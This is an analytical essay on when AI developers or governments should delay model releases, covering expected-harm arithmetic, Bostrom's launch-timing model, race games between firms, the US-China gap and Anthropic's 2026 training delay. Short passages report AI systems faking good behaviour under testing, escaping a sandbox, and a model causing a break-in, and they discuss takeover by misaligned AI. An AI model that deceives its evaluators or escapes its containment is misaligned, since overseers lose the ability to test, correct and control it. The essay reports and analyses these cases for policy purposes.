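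The attacker can't respond in this way while only the bank has the model. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the head start gets longer, and full liability is best once the head start is long enough. But a long head start also delays access for everyone else who could use the model. When broad access is valuable enough, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better.

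Gans finds that the best policy can be to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately, depending on these values. By his reasoning, a government that gives banks six months of early access would have grounds to hold them more fully responsible for later breaches. His analysis assumes that the bank starts with little exposure to attack, so it may not apply well where software has thousands of unrepaired flaws.

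### The model is already in use inside the company

AI Futures Notes objects to delaying only the public release. For the 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos and the day Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic's staff could work with abilities that the public could not buy. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so its internal systems keep advancing while the public waits. If the company produces a better model every two months and starts holding each one back for an extra two months, the public ends up one more model behind.

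The post is mainly about AI systems that do AI research. If a system with harmful goals designs its successor, it may pass those goals on, and the damage begins before anyone considers a public release. Testing the successor just before release may then be too late, since it might be able to fake good behaviour or escape. A wide gap also leaves the public and most officials unaware of what AI can do, and concentrates its power in a few companies.

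In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was behind a break-in at Hugging Face during internal testing. A hold on public release could not have prevented that. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned about misuse by people inside a company and theft of model weights, which pre-release testing does little to stop. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research went further after the break-in, writing that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

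That goes too far for misuse by outsiders. Anyone can try to misuse a model that is on sale, and most criminals lose that chance if it stays inside the company. AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but considers the effect unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful in the long run, because releasing a model lets people learn about its dangers by using it and lets more defenders prepare.

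The post also judges that models at the level of Mythos pose little risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. But holding a model back can be worthwhile to avoid much smaller harms. Preventing a wave of attacks that would close dozens of hospitals for a week, for example, could justify waiting a few weeks for repairs.

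Giving selected outsiders access to the model narrows the gap somewhat. The post argues that programmes like Glasswing still miss most of the benefit of public release, because only wide use reveals a model's real abilities and makes the public aware of them. This argument is persuasive for public understanding but much less so for software repair, because a few large firms maintain code that billions of people use.

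Public release has another drawback, which the post calls plausibly the biggest. Other developers can use the model for their own research or train their systems on its output, which speeds up AI development as a whole. AI Futures Notes guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, but does not estimate the size of either.

A developer or government can also meet the objection by checking models earlier. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment, and Hobbhahn and other evaluators want to test models during training. The post itself suggests in a footnote that companies should release their most capable models publicly before using them for AI research in-house.

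It lists California's SB 53 among the laws that could widen the gap. That seems mistaken, because SB 53 imposes no waiting period and also covers internal use. The worry applies better to the limits on GPT-5.6, which held back sales to the public but not OpenAI's own use of the model.

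## Working out how long to wait

A delay is worth it if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose delaying a model by a month costs $1 billion, and the model could cause $100 billion of damage. The delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of that damage by more than one percentage point. If the month costs only $330 million, roughly what Merali's results suggested, the probability has to fall by only about a third of a percentage point.

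A developer should delay another month only if that month prevents more expected harm than it costs. As an invented example, suppose the probability of $100 billion in damage starts at 6%, and testing lowers it by 3 points in the first month, 1.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Those months prevent expected harm of $3 billion, $1.5 billion and $500 million. If each month of delay costs $1 billion, the developer should stop after two. A regulator who looked only at the three-month total would approve the full delay, because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm and costs $3 billion, even though the third month costs $500 million more than it saves.

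The fall in probability has to be large in percentage points, not just relative to the starting risk. If the starting probability is only 0.5%, removing the risk completely prevents $500 million of expected harm, so a one-month delay that costs $1 billion isn't worth it, however good the tests are. The delay also has to prevent the harm rather than postpone it. If attackers would do the same damage in July instead of June, the delay achieves almost nothing.

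### When waiting also costs lives

This rule works well for damage that can be measured in money. It is much harder to use for a disaster that could kill everyone, so some researchers instead compare the lives that waiting could save with the lives it could lose. They are mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than the next ordinary model. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing if its launch goes well, or kill everyone if it goes badly. More safety research before the launch makes the bad outcome less likely, but people who die during the wait never get the cures.

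Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone, s the yearly rate at which research lowers p, and m the yearly death rate during the wait. If we ignore the value of the years before launch, the best date is the one that gives a person alive today the highest chance of being alive afterwards. Waiting a little longer reduces that chance at a rate of m × (1 − p), because some people die who would have survived the launch. It raises the chance at a rate of s × p, because the launch becomes safer. Waiting therefore pays until p has fallen to

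m ÷ (s + m).

With m at 2.5% and s at 50%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 4.8%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes about 2.9 years. Launching at once would give each person an 80% chance of survival. Waiting 2.9 years raises this to nearly 89%, even though about 7% of people die in the meantime. Waiting ten years gives 78%, which is worse than launching at once. Being a year early or late matters little, since launching after two or four years still gives about 88%.

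Here s is a continuous rate, so a value of 50% means the risk falls by about 39% over a year. If research halved the risk every year, the wait would be about two and a half years.

| Time research takes to halve the risk | s | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a starting risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 500% | 0.5% | 9 months |
| 8 months | 100% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 17 months | 50% | 4.8% | 2.9 years |
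| 2.3 years | 30% | 7.7% | 3.2 years |
| 4.6 years | 15% | 14.3% | 2.2 years |
| 6.9 years | 10% | 20% | None |

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, an early launch is better because research soon removes nearly all the risk, and after that people die waiting for almost no gain in safety. An early launch is also better if progress is very slow, because more people die during each year of waiting than the research saves.

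The result for slow progress is uncomfortable, since it means accepting a one in five chance that everyone dies. It also treats s as fixed, but a government could respond to slow progress by paying for more safety research, which would raise s and might make waiting worthwhile.

### Bostrom's 97% threshold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares the launch to risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise die. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could have a fatal heart attack in the meantime.

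His most striking figure comes from the simpler question of whether to launch now or never. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

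This doesn't mean people should launch at a risk of 97%, because they can also wait. With m at 2.5% and s at 50%, it is best to wait about six years even if the risk starts at 95%. Launching immediately at that risk would be best only if research lowered the risk by less than about 0.13% a year. The 97% threshold also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

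The annual death rate of 2.5% is one divided by the 40 remaining years. Holding it constant gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today are not old. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If the death rate m is 0.76%, the risk at which to launch falls from 4.8% to 1.5%, and the wait grows from 2.9 years to 5.2.

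Bostrom's more detailed models drop the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects moderate progress while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once the real system exists, they can probe it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after that, fast progress for perhaps a year, and then a slowdown. Waiting a month at that point therefore improves safety much more than waiting a month years earlier. For many of the risk levels and rates of progress he tries, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for a few months or years.

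Developers can use safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with risk r fails each test with probability r, and the developer launches early if it keeps passing. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 80%, passing three tests in a row raises the chance that it has the lower risk from 50% to 99%. If the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, the same three passes raise that chance only to 59%. Tests like these can identify a very risky system, but they can't show that a fairly safe one is safe enough to launch.

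Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Officials might write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger, or turn a temporary halt into a permanent one. Computing power might pile up during the pause and make progress explosive afterwards. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

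### Who counts and who decides

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the AI risk writer Olle Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom states the restriction openly, with "Existing People" in his subtitle, but it largely determines the answer. Suppose people alive today would accept a chance of survival one tenth lower than the best they could get, for the sake of everyone who might live later. In the example with a 20% starting risk, the wait then grows from 2.9 years to about nine, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 4.8% to 0.2%.

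Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a heart patient who chooses surgery for himself. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects most people to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000.

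Consent matters more because, as Bostrom himself points out, the best date differs between people. If the yearly death rate is about 10% for an 85-year-old and 0.1% for a 25-year-old, then with the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait is about four months for the older person and nine years for the younger one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait, since the old and sick have less to lose and less time left. That is a reasonable moral position, but a young person who disagrees with it could lose decades of life.

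The 97% threshold also depends on death being the worst outcome. A launch could leave people alive but in lasting servitude or pain, for example if a few people used the system to control everyone else. If every failed launch were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall to about 49%. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of failure tolerable, but he doesn't consider outcomes worse than death in setting his threshold.

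Finally, superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough would justify a longer wait. He says that if doctors were about to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years with about the same risk of death they now face in ten. With a death rate of 0.25% instead of 2.5%, his formula gives a wait of about eight years in the running example. But he treats the breakthrough as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main results may overstate the harm of waiting.

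### How much risk is more wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers what happens if AI mainly makes people richer, raising growth to 10% a year, but carries a yearly risk of extinction. He uses an American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is worth 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using the AI.

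As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If it is worth only a quarter as much, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

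Even under the first of these patterns, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should stop at once if the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, because the expected loss is then 12% of consumption. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

He also calculates the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking to get the technology at all.

| Value of an extra dollar after income doubles | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives unlimited wealth at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
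|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because money can only improve a life so much. Longer life justifies much more risk, because halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and that gain is in the same units as the loss from extinction. So Bostrom's high tolerance for risk comes from the prospect of far longer lives, not wealth. Someone who doubts that AI will extend life much should use the first two columns, and someone who also thinks the benefit of extra money falls quickly should accept a risk of only a few per cent.

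Jones leaves out safety research, though he notes that it may be best to wait until people can't reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added pauses to his model. A 2025 correction reported a coding error in the original results and found that a pause is best in some cases after all.

### Learning about harm before wide adoption

Most AI systems pose no risk of extinction, but people may still not know how much harm they will do. Waiting can then be the better choice, even when adopting immediately looks better than never adopting. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion of benefits a year over the next ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it would also cause $500 billion of damage that nobody could stop once it started. Adopting it now has an expected value of $50 billion. If people could learn whether it is harmful by waiting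 a year, without using it, they would adopt it only if it was safe. Waiting would give them a 90% chance of nine years of benefits, which has an expected value of $81 billion.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this kind of learning across many sectors of an economy. They find that the best path is gradual, usually with slow adoption at first and faster adoption later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, because there is more to lose from a mistake. Firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes an earlier version of the paper, which tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning together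 with restrictions in particular sectors.

Their argument is much weaker if people can undo the adoption. Suppose the harmful technology does $50 billion of damage a year, but the damage ends when people withdraw it. Adopting it now and withdrawing it after a year if it proves harmful is worth $86 billion, compared with $81 billion for waiting. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans shows that learning about harm through use can justify faster adoption when it is reversible. If people can learn only by using the technology, waiting a year loses a year of benefits and teaches them nothing.

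The chance to learn from a model's use is a much stronger reason to release a model the developer can withdraw than to publish weights it can't recall. But withdrawing a model does not undo a theft or death it has already helped cause.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a policy between waiting and full release. If expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. If it is high, the regulator allows only a beta test with a limited number of users, then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The test should be larger when the information it provides is more valuable, and smaller when each user exposes other people to more harm.

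Even a small test can have a good chance of revealing a harm. Suppose a test with a million users would be certain to reveal it, and the chance of finding it is proportional to the square root of the number of users, one of the patterns their model allows. A test with 10,000 users, or 1% as many, then has a 10% chance of revealing the harm, and a test with 250,000 has a 50% chance.

They explain why a tax on harm may not be a good substitute for the test. Suppose a product would earn $300 million, and society thinks it has a 10% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the developer should not release it. But a developer that thinks the chance is only 1% expects to pay $100 million in tax, and releases the product anyway. If the damage is more than the developer can pay, the tax deters it even less. A regulator could instead charge in advance and correct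 the tax for the developer's optimism, but then every developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

This is a good argument for testing before release, but it uses the regulator's estimate of the harm as the standard. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy keeps useful products off the market. The model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, which fits misinformation or addictive products better than bioweapons. One malicious user could cause a disaster, and a trial with 10,000 trustworthy people would reveal little about what that user could do. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the limited release of Claude Mythos as a real example of their beta test. That release produced information, but Anthropic chose partners to repair software, not to represent the people who would use the model after general release.

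Gans reaches a different conclusion about liability in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), a separate paper on which technologies researchers pursue. In many of his scenarios, making firms pay after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce the payments. Liability can't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue or to pay.

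### A cap on monthly risk and a deadline

A government could set a ceiling on the risk that developers run each month and a deadline for each stage of development, instead of choosing a launch date. The deadline is there because a rival would eventually catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan (not Gans) examines whether a government can meet both limits. He takes most of his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

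The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined here as people permanently losing control of AI. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so development can last up to 30 months. The ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three leading companies together, or 1.6% each.

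Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if a company uses all its computing power for safety research. The work would then take at least 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit. If the research is only half as productive as he assumes, it would take at least 34 months, which is too long. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit.

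The company also has to develop the system, so a workable plan needs somewhat more productive research. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples over the year. The company can then develop the system at the original speed using an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

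Customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because AI services become far more valuable near the end of the period. A real company would struggle to survive two and a half years without sales, and Gan assumes that its computing power keeps doubling anyway. If a government knew that research was at least as productive as he assumes, it could choose a plan with a smaller loss, with seven and a half months of safety research at the start and some service to customers afterwards. Under that plan, customers lose 4.1% of five-year services, though still about half of the first two years' services. It also leaves a risk of 8%.

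A monthly ceiling protects less than it may seem to. A risk of 4.9% a month for 30 months would add up to 77%. The total risk in Gan's plan is much lower because the monthly risk stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. A government that mainly cares about the total risk should also limit the total.

Slowing down can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing. Each advance to a stronger system adds risk, and so does each month that a dangerous system is in operation. A slower company makes the same advances but spends more months operating dangerous systems. In Gan's scenario, rules that limit computing power for development and stretch the period to 30 months raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the research is useless.

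Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause is best at the start, when the current system is still fairly safe and the research can protect every later one. Bostrom wants the pause near the end, when researchers can study the real system. The disagreement depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If half of those lessons become useless along the way and research becomes three times as productive, the best starting point in Gan's scenario moves from the beginning to just after month nine.

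Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that a month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of the later danger. He derived that figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would reduce the 75% risk to about 40%, by assuming that those rules would act like a 12-month pause. The 75% is also a judgement. Gan notes that one group of forecasters puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for catastrophe. If the starting risk were 10%, giving up the same services could remove at most 10 percentage points of risk, instead of 67.

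The amount of service lost to waiting depends heavily on the estimate of research productivity. A government that can rule out only values below 69% of Gan's assumption has to use the plan that gives up 13% of five years' services, while one that can rule out all values below Gan's assumption gives up 4.1%. Experiments that measured how much safety research reduces danger, and how much of that benefit carries over to stronger systems, could therefore greatly shorten customers' wait.

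## Allowing for rivals who do not wait

Holding a model back may not reduce misuse if a rival already sells a similar one. The delay still protects people from faults in the developer's own model. But some customers will switch to the rival instead of waiting, and if the rival did less testing, those customers end up with the riskier product.

### A release game with two firms

Competition also gives each developer a reason to release too early. Suppose two firms have equally good models, and each can release now, after one month of tests or after two (all the figures here are invented). If they release together, each earns $300 million. If one releases first, it earns $400 million and the other earns $200 million. An untested model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. One month of tests lowers that to 4%, and two months to 2%. An accident costs each firm $1 billion, whichever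 model causes it, because customers turn against the whole industry.

If both release now, each earns $300 million but expects to lose $100 million from the risk of its own model and $100 million from the risk of its rival's. The table gives one firm's expected profit for each combination of the two firms' choices.

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests for one month | Rival tests for two months |
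|---|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | $100 million | $260 million | $280 million |
| Firm tests for one month | $60 million | $220 million | $340 million |
| Firm tests for two months | $80 million | $140 million | $260 million |

If both firms test for two months, each earns $260 million. But a firm that expects its rival to test for two months can earn $340 million by releasing after one. If the rival expects that, it does best by releasing immediately. The first firm then does best by releasing immediately too, so both sell untested models and earn $100 million each.

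Going first is worth $100 million to a firm, while skipping the first month of tests costs it only $60 million in extra risk. Skipping the tests also adds $60 million of risk for its rival, which the firm has no reason to count.

A rule that makes both firms test for two months raises each firm's profit from $100 million to $260 million, and neither has to trust the other. If a one-month rule applies to only one firm, that firm's profit falls to $60 million and its rival's rises to $260 million. The expected number of accidents falls from 0.20 to 0.14, compared with 0.08 if the one-month rule applies to both.

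A rule that suits both firms can still be bad for society, because customers can't use either model during the tests. If a month's wait costs customers $330 million, the rough figure from Merali's results, the first month of tests is worthwhile only if an accident would also do more than $750 million of damage to people outside the two firms.

Firms might also hold back voluntarily if they expect to compete again. Suppose they agree to test each new model for a month. A firm that breaks the agreement gains $40 million once, but if its rival then stops cooperating, it loses $120 million in every later round. The agreement can hold if each firm can see what the other is doing and expects another round.

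In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

### More competitors and a bigger prize

Most formal models of the race concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, examines how the number of competitors affects safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, they assume that being first is enormously valuable, that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone, and that money spent on speed can't also go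 to safety. They find that as more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

A much simpler example than theirs shows why. Suppose each firm divides a fixed budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and its chance of a safe launch is the share of its budget spent on safety. With two firms, each does best by spending a third of its budget on speed, so the chance of disaster is 33%. With three firms it is 40%, and with five it is 44%, as each extra competitor adds less risk than the one before.

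They also find that firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. If the others are racing anyway, a firm that drops out still suffers from any catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning. However, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too.

In the model, limits on computing power don't always improve safety. When there are only a few firms, giving them more resources can improve it, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. A public project that puts safety first can also make private firms more cautious.

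The most important assumption is how much of the prize goes to the winner. Several American companies are now within a few months of each other, and being second is still good business. As long as that is true, companies are under less pressure to cut corners than they would be in a race where the winner takes everything.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies that extreme case and reaches a bleaker result. Suppose whoever launches first has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that hurts every firm equally. A firm that expects its rival to launch tomorrow faces the same 20% risk whether it launches today or waits. The only difference is that launching today gives it an 80% chance of winning the prize. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect its decision, whether the loss is $10 billion per firm or $10 trillion.

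This holds only if the rival will launch regardless and its system is just as dangerous. If waiting would make the first launch safer, the size of the disaster matters again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. The players in that model choose before the race begins, while in Tan's they are already racing.

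Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe launches and having the winner share the prize. Sharing reduces the reward for being first and, unlike liability, doesn't require anyone to collect damages after a disaster. He also predicts that smaller accidents will not slow the race. But Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August 2026 the company paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. OpenAI may not have believed it was in a winner-takes-all race, though, in which case Tan's prediction would not apply.

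### Why a fixed delay can backfire

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) compares four remedies for premature release. It assumes that a model's quality improves with development time, that releasing first brings an advantage, and that firms don't bear all the harm from releasing too soon. Under these assumptions, firms release earlier than is best for society.

In this model, a minimum quality standard can produce the best release date, but a mandatory delay can lower the quality of the models people get, because firms compete to announce first and a model's quality is fixed before the waiting period begins. Suppose two firms would each release after six months of work, and a rule then makes them wait two months after submitting a model. If both submit after five months to get ahead, customers wait seven months for a model with only five months of work in it.

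The problem mostly disappears if developers can keep improving the model during the wait. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 while the model was off the market, so work on safeguards can continue during a hold, although testers then need time to check the changes.

A minimum standard also lets a firm release sooner by testing faster. But it works only if the regulator can measure whether an AI system meets it, which is hard when dangers are rare or deliberately hidden. Voluntary commitments can also work in the model if rivals can observe them and find them credible. A tax on the harm from unsafe releases only partly helps, because a firm still gains by taking sales from its rival, and society doesn't share that gain.

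### Measuring the gap with China

A US rule can bind every American developer but not their Chinese rivals. How much this matters depends on how far behind those rivals are, and recent measurements of that gap vary widely.

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. But on 8 December, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), on the business site Huxiu, reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points.

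Questions that are not public now count for 60% of the index's score, and complex tasks for AI agents count for 55%. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so Chinese models may have looked better than they were when the index showed narrower gaps. American companies also released several strong models in the autumn. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

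The lead has to be measured in months to be compared with a delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks and downloadable models.

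If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would not necessarily catch up in six months, because a six-month lead means only that the best Chinese model can do today what the best American model could do six months ago. If the Chinese developers progress half as fast as the Americans did, they would need a year. The Artificial Analysis scores give a wider range. Closing an 18-point gap would take 18 months at one point a month, but less than three months at the recent American pace. Neither pace is likely to last, and the Americans' published methods and products would make catching up easier.

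### Do safety checks hand China the lead?

A 30-day hold is a sixth of a six-month lead and a twelfth of a 12-month lead. But a hold on public release doesn't shorten the lead in development, because the company's researchers keep working, often with the model that is on hold. Foreign rivals gain a month in the market, and that gain stays at one month even if the company repeats the hold for every new model.

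A check that stops development sets a company back far more. Suppose a company produces a better model every two months, and a rule makes it stop all work for a month after each one. Each model then takes three months instead of two, so the company loses four months of progress a year. A rival that progresses at the company's old speed would close a six-month lead in 18 months. At that speed, the rival would close even a 12-month lead during the year of delay in Gan's deadline model.

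Delaying a release can also slow rivals down. Some developers use distillation, which means training their own model on the output of a stronger one, and they can't easily do this until the stronger model is available. Ahmed lists export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese laboratories may fall further behind. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, delaying an American model by a month delays them too, and the American lead shrinks by less than a month.

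Chips probably matter more to the American lead over China than a few weeks of testing. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what China's DeepSeek has. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz supports three bills on the chip trade for this reason. Tighter chip controls could make up for some of the time lost to checks, but they could also make China less willing to agree to shared limits.

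Events since June are a rough test of the claim that checks on US models let China take the lead. The US government held back GPT-5.6, made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and began reviewing models before release, yet the US lead over China on the Artificial Analysis index was much wider in December than in January. This is weak evidence, because those delays lasted only two or three weeks and the index changed. Still, anyone who claims that short checks let China take the lead has to explain why the US lead grew.

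Customers might still switch to Chinese models, many of which anyone can download and run. Low prices used to be a strong reason to switch, but by December GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index at an average of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A customer waiting a month for a new American model would usually do better with another American one. Price matters less to customers who need control. Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese model because American ones refused to analyse an attack, and a foreign firm that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to want a model that no government can withdraw. Refusals and sudden bans like these do more to push customers away than a short delay with a known end date.

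The number of Chinese developers could also matter. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese companies. By Bueno de Mesquita's reasoning, more competitors mean more pressure to cut corners. A company well behind the leaders adds little to that pressure, but it can still publish model weights that nobody can withdraw.

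### The case against deregulating to win

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that this idea depends on three false assumptions.

He first disputes that deregulation produces a lasting lead. The gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he sees no sense in giving up permanent safeguards for an advantage that lasts months. The wider gap in December 2026 weakens this evidence, but even a one-year lead is short compared with how long it can take to rebuild an abandoned inspection system. Supporters of speed can reply that a few months could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself. That argument is strongest against rules that stop AI research and has little force against a check on public release.

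He also disputes that rules slow innovation much. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites a review that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Evidence from cars and factories is an imperfect guide to AI, and GovAI's count of models that arrived late in Europe shows that some rules do delay products. But many of those delays came from unclear rules, which supports his argument for clear ones.

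His third argument is that deregulation makes a country less secure even if it wins. Weak safeguards help attackers and propagandists now, could make biological weapons easier to build later, and could eventually lead a government to deploy a system it can't control. A country that races ahead with poorly protected models is also building tools that its rivals can steal. This is his best argument, because it doesn't depend on the size of the lead. It shows that having no safeguards is dangerous, but not that any particular check prevents enough harm to justify the delay it causes.

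### The announcements of 30 November 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

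*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the other steps. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and limited internal use of one model until more testing is done. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Models already on sale stay available.

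Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News reported that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, losing six weeks means losing as much progress as Anthropic would have made in 12 weeks a year earlier.

But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments and find better methods during the delay, so they will know more when the large run starts in January than they would have in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

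Amodei says the smaller experiments will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Both statements can be true, because the next model may arrive weeks late while more dangerous abilities, which depend on years of accumulated research, arrive only days late.

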